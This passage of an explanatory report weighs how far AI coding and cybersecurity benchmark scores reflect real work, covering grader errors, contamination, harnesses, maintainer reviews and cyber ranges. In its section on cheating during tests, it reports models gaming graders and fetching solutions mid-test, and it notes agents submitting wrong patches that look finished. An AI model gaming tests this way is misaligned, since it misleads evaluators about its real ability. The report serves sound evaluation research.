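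Datacurve had already criticised SWE-bench Pro in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve found that the benchmark's graders gave the wrong verdict on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed. OpenAI's 30% counts faulty tasks rather than wrong verdicts, and a grader can reach the right verdict on a faulty task. Datacurve also has a stake in the criticism because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* notes that DeepSWE has since replaced SWE-bench Pro in two indices compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's audit makes serious grading problems more believable, but it doesn't confirm Datacurve's figure.

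A third audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, examined 100 randomly chosen tasks, which avoids the bias of looking only where models fail. The audit, a post on the forum LessWrong, relied at least partly on Claude's analysis. It emphasises lenient tests, some of which barely check the requested function. It also describes tests that require a mistake. In a project called flipt, someone had written the operator "is not one of" so that it did the same as "is one of". The project later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests. They require the operator to return "false" when 3 is not in the list, so an agent that implements it correctly fails.

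Despite these audits, SWE-bench Pro was still among the nine coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues found in recent model reports.

### Correcting a score for wrong verdicts

If an evaluator can estimate how often the grader errs in each direction, simple algebra gives a corrected score. The estimate has two parts. The true-pass rate is the share of right solutions that the grader accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The observed score mixes the two:

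observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

If an agent scores 70%, and the grader accepts 95% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the agent's true success rate is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 61.5%. In 1,000 attempts, the agent would produce about 615 correct solutions and 385 wrong ones. The grader would accept about 585 of the correct solutions and 115 of the wrong ones, for a total of 700 passes. About 16% of the passes (115 of 700) would therefore be wrong. This differs from the 30% false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts.

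The same 70% can correspond to very different true rates, as these invented cases show.

| Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | True rate behind an observed 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 95% | 20% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 30% | 61.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 86.7% |
| 75% | 30% | 88.9% |

In the last row, the grader still accepts 30% of wrong solutions, but the score is almost 19 points too low. A capable agent produces many more right solutions than wrong ones, so the grader has more chances to reject a right solution than to accept a wrong one, and the two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out.

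Estimating the two rates takes the most work, because experts have to judge a sample of attempts that passed and a sample that failed, ideally without knowing the verdicts. Reviewing only passing patches, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), means assuming that there are no false fails. The answer is also sensitive to errors in the rates. In the table, raising the false-pass rate from 20% to 40% changes the answer by 12 points.

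Grading errors also make models look closer together than they are. With the rates in the worked example, an observed gap of 5 points between two models corresponds to a true gap of 5 / 0.65, or 7.7 points. This calculation assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both models, which won't be true if one of them has been exposed to the answers.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark's tasks or their solutions, raises scores. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from GitHub, because developers train models on public code, and the fixes may also appear in release notes and discussions.

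One sign of contamination is success on tasks that should be almost impossible. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task involves Django, a library for building websites. The tests for it require a new option called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the option might have been introduced around Django 4.1, and then added it. An experienced Django programmer might have remembered the same thing, so contamination and expertise aren't perfectly distinct. Either way, this knowledge wouldn't help with the manager's billing system, whose code and release notes are private.

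Another symptom is that a model can recite the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the human fix, and could try different approaches over 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. Because GPT-5 might have revealed the answer in its questions, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini produced the new line of code and its location from the identification number alone.

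This is good evidence that contamination exists, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could recite. Reciting a fix under persistent questioning also doesn't prove that the model relied on it during an ordinary test. OpenAI reports evidence that models succeeded more often on problems they had seen, but it doesn't give the size of the effect, so an evaluator can't tell how many points to subtract. A more practical check is to run the same agent on comparable unpublished tasks and see how far the score drops, though the new tasks may simply be harder.

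The same questioning found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro. Some models knew details of some tasks, but none could reproduce a complete human-written fix word for word.

### Cheating during the test

A model that has never seen an answer may still obtain it during the test, or exploit a weakness in the scoring. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "solution contamination" and the second "grader gaming". Both raise the score. CAISI's definition depends on whether the model passed by doing the task the test was meant to set, not on whether it broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing something wrong.

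How often cheating happens depends on the model and on what the test environment permits. CAISI reviewed its own evaluation records and found that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified attempts. Cheating at those rates would barely affect a score. NIST reports that CAISI identified three cases on Cybench by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the other models it tested. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

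NIST mentions that a model's performance fell by about 15% in one experiment when researchers blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. It also describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who altered common benchmarks so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These rates don't transfer to ordinary tests, which can be passed honestly, but the trend makes it risky to rely on low cheating rates from older models.

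A benchmark may also have a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. Centre for Software Excellence cites an audit by a group at Berkeley, which found that an agent could get near-perfect scores on every major agent benchmark the group examined without solving a single task. The audit shows what is possible, but an evaluator has to read the agent's records to find out what happened in a particular test. An AI system can do an initial review of those records. NIST reports that CAISI's automatic review was more reliable when it had the intended solutions for comparison.

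People who submit agents to a leaderboard can also break the rules, deliberately or by accident. The Terminal-Bench team lists several such cases in its *Leaderboard integrity update*. The team removed some submissions and rescored part of another, from the company ForgeCode, after finding that the agent had used solutions from outside the test.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

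OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro figures imply that the top-scoring model passed dozens of tasks that OpenAI's reviewers counted as broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passes about 587 tasks and fails 144. The reviewers found 200 broken tasks by one count and 249 by another. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count and 105 by the higher.

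OpenAI's categories partly explain the passes on faulty tasks, because low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass. Such tests were the main fault in about 30 tasks by the lower count and 69 by the higher. Even if all of these tasks were passed, at least 26 passes by the lower count, or 36 by the higher, were on tasks whose main fault should make them harder: an overly strict test, an underspecified prompt or a misleading prompt.

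Agents can still pass overly strict tests, even though these tests reject many correct solutions. An agent that follows the project's naming habits, for example, may happen to choose the name that the test expects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* explains that the benchmark's makers also added a "requirements" section to the task descriptions to make up for strict tests, and that these sections often give away much more of the human solution than an agent needs. Contamination or cheating could account for other passes, but OpenAI's audit doesn't measure how much either contributed.

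An overly strict test can reject a correct solution, but a solution that passes it probably works. With a low-coverage test, the passes are doubtful. So "30% broken" doesn't mean that 30% of the score is false. If every pass on a low-coverage task was wrong, the 80.3% would fall to 76.2% using the lower count of such tasks, or 70.9% using the higher. If instead all 144 failures were correct solutions that strict tests or incomplete prompts had ruled out, the true rate would be 100%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the audit alone can't narrow the range much, and misleading prompts and unreviewed tasks add more uncertainty. A lead of two or three points on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence of which model is better.

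SWE-bench Verified has a smaller version of the same puzzle. Centre for Software Excellence gives Claude Opus 4.7's score as 87.6%, so it failed 62 tasks. OpenAI had found 82 tasks in the benchmark with faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, so Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of them. Contamination is a more plausible explanation here, since OpenAI found that earlier models could reproduce answers from memory.

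### What the harness contributes

Gorinova and colleagues argue that benchmark users routinely forget the harness and credit the whole result to the model. They work at Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the harness matters. But their main evidence comes from the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on Terminal-Bench with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 75.3% with a harness called Capy. The stated margins of error are under 3 points each, so the 17.3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Gorinova and colleagues list nine harnesses in all. The top score is 79.8%, from ForgeCode, but the Terminal-Bench team rescored some of ForgeCode's attempts. The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, because different companies submitted the entries and may have set the model to use different amounts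 of computation on each task.

A harness can raise or lower a score. If it handles long outputs badly or gives up after the first error, the model will look weaker than it would in a better product. A harness that its makers have tuned to a particular benchmark may do much worse on a customer's code than on that benchmark. Two signs of these problems are that the score changes a lot when only the harness changes, and that the records are full of failed tool calls or attempts that ran out of time.

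A common remedy is to test every model in the same harness, as the Center for AI Safety does for the SWE-bench Pro scores on its dashboard (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). This removes one difference between models, but it may still favor some of them. Gorinova and colleagues point out that a developer may have trained a model to use tools in a way that suits some harnesses better than others.

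Statistics offer another approach. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They give each model a number for ability, each harness another, and each task a number for difficulty. The probability of success is then:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(model + harness − difficulty))

Suppose a hypothetical AI model with an ability of 1.0 attempts a task with a difficulty of 1.0. Its chance of success is 62% with a good harness, rated 0.5, and 38% with a poor one, rated −0.5. On an easy task with a difficulty of −1.5, the same change of harness lowers the chance only from 95% to 88%. In this statistical model, the harness matters most on tasks near the limit of what the agent can do.

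Ge and colleagues fitted these numbers to public results from four coding benchmarks. The fitted numbers predicted results for new pairings of model and harness significantly better than simple averages did, as long as the data included both the model and the harness in other pairings. They assume that a harness adds the same amount to every model's ability. But Gorinova and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues, who concluded that a harness's effectiveness depends on how well it fits the model, so the separate numbers are best treated as approximations.

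Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require each submission to state the exact model, harness version, environment and dataset version, and to include at least one run that changes something other than the model. For the manager with the billing system, the simplest precaution is to find a score for the same model in the harness the company would use, or to run that model and harness on a sample of tasks whose tests someone has checked.

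## Comparing passing code with code that a maintainer would accept

Before merging a change, a project's maintainers read the code to check things the tests don't, including whether the code fits the rest of the project and whether someone else will be able to work on it later. These checks matter for the manager's second and third premises because the billing team would have to merge and maintain whatever the agent wrote. One way to check those premises is to show maintainers the patches that passed the tests.

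### METR's maintainer study

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, made this comparison in March 2026 by having four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the software testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

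Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. For the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every attempt that failed the tests. The 31 failed patches were a partial check on that assumption. They covered 27 issues, and a valid fix had failed the tests on only one of them.

METR put the patches into private copies of the projects on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or an AI model had written each one. The reviews differed from normal practice in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because maintainers usually expect contributors to supply tests.

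Reviewers can be inconsistent or simply strict, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR used that figure as a baseline and divided the models' acceptance rates by it:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

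On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of attempts, and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

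The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in that baseline. With so few patches, the true baseline could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap at roughly 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Its size is therefore quite uncertain, but it is hard to attribute the gap merely to fussy reviewers. METR also tried a more forgiving standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Adjusted scores were still about half of the test scores.

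The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, had bugs, or broke other code. Better tests might catch these false passes. Other patches worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards, problems the tests were never meant to detect.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model, and pass rates alone would not show much of this change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus got few additional patches accepted, but on many tasks where its predecessor had failed the tests, its patches fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

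METR found weaker evidence that the gap was widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. When METR included only models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

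METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. Its reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of the projects. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February, the month before the study appeared. The study is good evidence that 2025 test scores overstated how often maintainers would merge an agent's first draft, but the manager can't use it to work out how large the gap is for a model on sale now.

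### Agents' pull requests in public projects

Li and colleagues, cited by Gorinova and colleagues, studied 456,000 pull requests that agents wrote in 61,000 public repositories. Maintainers' acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, compared with headline scores of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

These figures come from different tasks and conditions than METR's experiment, although they look like the direct evidence on near transfer that the experiment could only approximate. They are also higher than the unadjusted 23% in METR's study, probably in part because people using agents can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, correct the code themselves, or send the agent back to fix what the reviewer disliked. An accepted pull request may therefore contain substantial human work.

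The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Suppose that two equally good agents each get 80% of their easy changes (such as corrections to documentation) and 30% of their hard ones accepted. If 68% of the first agent's changes are easy, its overall acceptance rate is 0.68 × 80 + 0.32 × 30, or 64%. If only 10% of the second agent's changes are easy, its rate is 35%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice of tasks alone could produce the whole range that Li and colleagues found.

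Reviewers also differ in how much they require. The owner of a small hobby project may merge an agent's change after a glance, while the maintainers of a large project may ask for several rounds of revision. A closed pull request doesn't always mean the code was bad, because maintainers also close sound ones when someone else has already fixed the problem or when they no longer want the feature. Gorinova and colleagues consider acceptance closer to the truth than a test result, but they describe it as "delayed and confounded". It would be more informative to compare agents on similar changes in the same projects, and then check how many of the merged changes later had to be undone.

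### Writing a maintainer's standards into the grader

FrontierCode, whose first version Cognition released in June 2026, tries to measure mergeability without a fresh human review of every patch. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects set the criteria in advance and decided which were blockers, meaning faults that would stop them merging a change. Besides the usual tests, the grader has several less common checks:

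- It runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the faulty code hasn't captured the problem.
- It checks the scope of the patch by limiting which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. For some tasks, an AI model also checks that the change stays inside a particular function.
- If a solution uses different names from the reference solution, an AI tool can adapt the tests to fit before running them. This is meant to avoid rejecting good solutions for superficial reasons.
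- An AI judge compares the patch with written criteria for quality, such as readability and the project's conventions.

In one task, a C++ program had to print every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used its new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

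The maintainer's objection is reasonable, and an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Another maintainer might still have accepted the patch. METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's reasons for blocking a patch are not a universal standard.

Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to get a deliberately bad solution past the grader and then submitting a valid solution that differs from the reference. Cognition claims a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

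Claude Opus 4.8 led at the June launch with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1 of that set. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a harder replacement with larger changes and 43% more blockers. The replacement also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one piece of code and a parallel piece has the same bug, the agent should fix both without being asked.

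| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Opus 5.5's 45.5% is an average of weighted marks, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and no patch can score above 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, so the figure may understate how often the model's ordinary work is good enough.

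Some models score about the same on one benchmark and very differently on another. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Cognition's own SWE-2 model 73.0% on DeepSWE, which tests only how the software behaves. Astra leads by almost 19 points on FrontierCode 2.0, which has a maintainer's rubric. Much of that gap may come from FrontierCode's harder tasks rather than from SWE-2 writing working code that maintainers would dislike, since Astra also leads by about 31 points on Terminal-Bench 4, which has no such rubric.

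Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it runs the benchmark and also sells coding agents. However, its own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among the eight models it compared when it moved to the new version of the benchmark. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an open model, and it led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old tasks and 6.2 on the new ones. The gains from the extra training seem to have carried over to the harder tasks, although Cognition built both sets.

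### Testing more than the patch

SWE Atlas, from the company that made SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI, tests some of the work that surrounds a bug fix. In *SWE Atlas is Complete*, Siegel (2026) describes its three parts as understanding a system before changing it, checking that it behaves correctly, and keeping its structure sound as it grows. Only the third part mainly involves changing the software itself.

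In the first part of *SWE Atlas*, the agent answers 124 questions about codebases, covering the overall design of a system, the cause of a fault, or what a new team member would need to know. The second part has 90 test-writing tasks. The grader evaluates the agent's tests with mutation testing, which means planting faults in the code and checking whether the tests catch them. The third part has 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does. According to the *SWE Atlas* refactoring page, these require about twice as many changed lines as SWE-bench Pro tasks.

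The instructions often leave out details, as a colleague's request might. An AI judge then applies a rubric that covers, for example, how complete an answer is or how easy the new code would be to maintain. According to Berndt and colleagues, an attempt must satisfy every mandatory item and pass any required automatic checks. They consider the rubrics in SWE Atlas and FrontierCode a good start, but say researchers still have to establish how well such scores reflect code quality.

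The company Mercor publishes leaderboards for the question-answering part of *SWE Atlas*. The top score is 52.7% on the 124 public questions and 40.0% on an extended set that adds 50 more. If both leaderboards cover the same models and the extended score weights all 174 questions equally, the leader on the public set answered at most about four of the 50 new questions correctly. The new questions may be much harder, or contamination could have raised scores on the public ones. The two top scores aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

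Comparing scores over time poses a smaller problem. In July 2026, Scale doubled the number of steps newer models could take on the *SWE Atlas* questions, from 250 to 500, so a newer model's lead over an older one may partly reflect the higher limit.

### Wrong work that looks finished

METR's reviewers mostly saw patches that had passed hidden tests. On the billing system, nobody will have written hidden tests for a bug a customer reported this morning, so the reviewer will also see patches that would have failed them. Mehta, who ran the experiment described earlier with 50 tasks and five runs per task, measured how often agents submit such patches. The last column of this table is derived from the other two.

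| Model | Runs in which it submitted a patch | Runs in which it fixed the bug | Submitted patches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |

Claude fixed the most bugs, but Gemini's patches were slightly more likely to be right, because Gemini more often ended a run without submitting anything. Which model is better for the company depends partly on how much work it is for a developer to read a bad patch.

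Mehta is most concerned about the pattern described earlier, in which GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch on all five runs of each of 19 tasks. He calls this silent semantic failure, because nothing crashes and the work looks finished. Such tasks accounted for 80% of Llama 4's unsuccessful runs and 68% of GPT-5's, compared with 40% for Claude and 16% for Gemini.

Two simple remedies had little effect. Mehta told GPT-5 and Claude to explain how they understood the bug before editing any code. GPT-5's success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%. He also told GPT-5 to begin by writing a test that failed because of the bug. This reduced its silent failures from 19 tasks to 16, but its success rate barely changed, at 44.0%. Shorter runs were somewhat more likely to be silent failures, which could help a team decide what to check first, but the correlation was weak (−0.26).

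Faults in the benchmark may have caused some of these failures. An overly strict test will reject a good patch on every run, which looks the same in the results as an agent repeating a mistake. All four models failed the same eight of the 50 tasks on every run, and Mehta interprets these tasks as traps where the obvious reading of the report is misleading. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, or about eight tasks in a typical sample of 50. Mehta's sample wasn't random and the match may be a coincidence, but someone would need to read the patches for those eight tasks before attributing all the failures to the agents.

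Faulty tests are less likely to explain failures on tasks that other models solved. Sixteen tasks were silent failures for only one model, so the agents caused at least some of the failures. Mehta used a very simple harness, and a commercial product with a separate review step might catch more errors. All four models are also older than the current leaders. His results are stronger evidence that a company should count wrong submissions than evidence of how many to expect from a new agent.

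### The rest of a developer's job

Even a strict review of a patch begins after someone has decided what the software should do. If a customer says that an invoice "looks wrong", a developer may need to ask what they expected, check what the contract allows and find out whether the finance team wants something else. FrontierCode's short prompts require an agent to infer some of this from the code, but they don't test whether it would notice that it needed to ask, or know whom to ask. Gorinova and colleagues report that practitioners consistently name the quality of the specification, rather than the model's ability, as the main bottleneck.

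Benchmarks only partly cover design. Refactoring tasks and quality rubrics can show whether an agent respects a codebase's existing structure. They are much less useful for judging how well it would decide whether to split a billing system into separate services or replace a payment provider's library. Such decisions may have several defensible answers, and the problems caused by a poor one can take months to appear. An agent can also pass every test while making the codebase slightly worse with each change, for instance by duplicating an existing function.

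Reviewing someone else's change is a different task from writing one, and patch benchmarks test only the writing. METR's maintainers had to judge whether unfamiliar code was safe to merge and explain what was wrong with it. The SWE Atlas questions are closer to review because they test whether an agent understands the code, but an agent could explain a system accurately and still approve a bad change to it.

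These benchmarks also don't follow a change after the agent submits it, so the agent never has to extend its own work six months later or repair it after an outage. Berndt and colleagues want future benchmarks to measure such long-term effects, but caution that automatic measures of code structure wouldn't be enough on their own. Gorinova and colleagues point to reverted changes and incidents in live systems, which may take weeks to show up and can't always be traced to a single patch.

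## Comparing security exercises with attacks and defence on real networks

Success is often easier to establish in security work than in judging whether a patch is good enough to merge, because an agent that attacks a network either reaches the protected data or fails to. Near transfer, meaning whether success in exercises carries over to similar work on real networks, is still an open question. For example, the manager may read that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench's puzzles and wonder whether a similar agent could break into the company's own systems.

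Evidence on this question comes from five settings, listed here from the least realistic to the most.

| Setting | What it tests or adds | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Finding and exploiting a weakness in one practice system | Choosing a target, since every puzzle has a solution |
| Reproduction of a known flaw | Real software instead of a puzzle | Discovering the flaw, since the agent often gets a description of it |
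| Cyber range | A long attack across many machines | Defenders, and any cost for being noticed |
| Authorised test on a live network | Undiscovered flaws, irrelevant machines and people who must read false reports | Defenders who try to stop the tester |
| Real incident | Targets that nobody prepared for a test | A count of the attempts that failed |

The order is only approximate, because a range with an active defender can be harder to attack than a live network whose staff have agreed to let the tester through.

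### Puzzles, known flaws and the choice of a target

The best AI agents can now solve most of the puzzles used in security exercises. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that publicly available models solved every puzzle in a set, each in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether. A person stepped in only when a process hung.

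As with Claude Fable 5, refusals can hide a model's skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench when Kassianik and colleagues first tested it, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. After their account passed an OpenAI verification check, the model scored 87.2%. They don't attribute the whole increase to verification, since OpenAI may also have changed its systems between the two sets of runs.

Some vendors claim that security puzzles are now a solved game. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, base this claim on five contests that their company's agent entered. Its biggest win, 41 of 45 flags and a $50,000 prize, came in a contest among AI teams. In a much larger contest with human teams, it captured 30 of 77 flags in the three hours it competed. The results show that the agent is very fast, but not that the puzzles are solved, and the paper concedes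 that such an agent may be brittle against unfamiliar targets or active defenders.

Scores are lower when the task involves real software. In the ExploitGym benchmark, the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The benchmark includes flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and in the core of the Linux operating system, which are harder targets than most practice websites. GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on Cybench, so one model's security score can vary widely with the tasks. The gap doesn't measure the effect of realism alone, because the budgets and harnesses also differed.

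Even a task built on a real flaw may give the agent much of the answer. In an early experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Siddik cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of serious, publicly known flaws when given their published descriptions and 7% without them. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the difference illustrates how much a description can help.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of targets more directly by running 40 vulnerable web services at once. The agent had to find the services, decide which to pursue and give up on unpromising ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags and two wrong ones. GPT-5.2 also worked through all 40 services within its budget but found only seven flags, all correct. Some of the services may have been too hard for these 2025 models, but covering every target still didn't mean making progress on most of them.

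### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test whether an agent can sustain a long attack. The range simulates a company's network, and the agent has to work across several machines to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with partial credit for each milestone reached. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

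In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, a simulated industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version never finished that range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

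Long attacks are hard because an agent has to succeed at every step, and a small improvement at each step could double the completion rate. If all 32 steps were independent and had the same chance of success, s, an agent would finish with probability s³². A 30% completion rate would then correspond to 96.3% success per step, and a 60% rate to 98.4%. These figures aren't estimates of Mythos Preview's reliability, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry.

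With only ten attempts, chance has a large effect on the completion rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find the range of true success rates that fit a small number of results. For an observed rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 37% of such comparisons, by Fisher's exact test. The completion counts alone are weak evidence that the newer version is better at this range. Its success on the second range is further evidence of improvement. If AISI ran 100 attempts and 30 succeeded, the first interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%, but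 each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

Even an 11% chance of success per attempt, the low end of the first interval, would be enough for a persistent attacker, who would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 90% of the time. A company that wants an agent to test its network every month needs it to succeed more than 60% of the time, the high end of that interval.

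The intervals also cover only chance variation between attempts on the same range. Ten attempts on one network give little information about how success varies between networks, and AISI has published results for just two.

### Adding defenders

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI still listed these gaps in July 2026. Agents also start with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

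Detection matters more in a long attack because each step is another chance to be noticed. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of catching and removing an attacker at each of 32 steps. An attack that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.95³²). The 5% figure is invented, and a careful attacker could reduce it. However, an agent that has never been penalised for detectable activity has had no reason to learn to be careful.

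In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker in cyber ranges with and without AI defenders. Without a defender, the attacker captured 41% of the flags across eight scenarios on the open platform MHBench, and took complete control in the professional exercises it attempted. With a defender, its success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario. On two MHBench networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the flags captured from 100% to none. In a military intelligence exercise, defence reduced the number of machines taken from all 16 to none. The attacker did better against a simulated company, where the defender slowed it by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%.

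These results support AISI's caution about undefended ranges, but they come from a company that sells AI security agents, working with its partners. The defender also had a considerable advantage in some setups. On MHBench, one type of defender had full administrative access to every machine and could close weaknesses across the network within minutes. It may have succeeded largely through these quick repairs, with little need to detect an attack. A company whose staff must test every change before applying it couldn't work that fast.

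### Agents and professionals on a live university network

The most detailed comparison on a live network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025). A penetration test is an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses before a criminal does. In this study, ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines, some of them reachable only from inside the university. Each tester got a student-level account and a computer with standard security tools.

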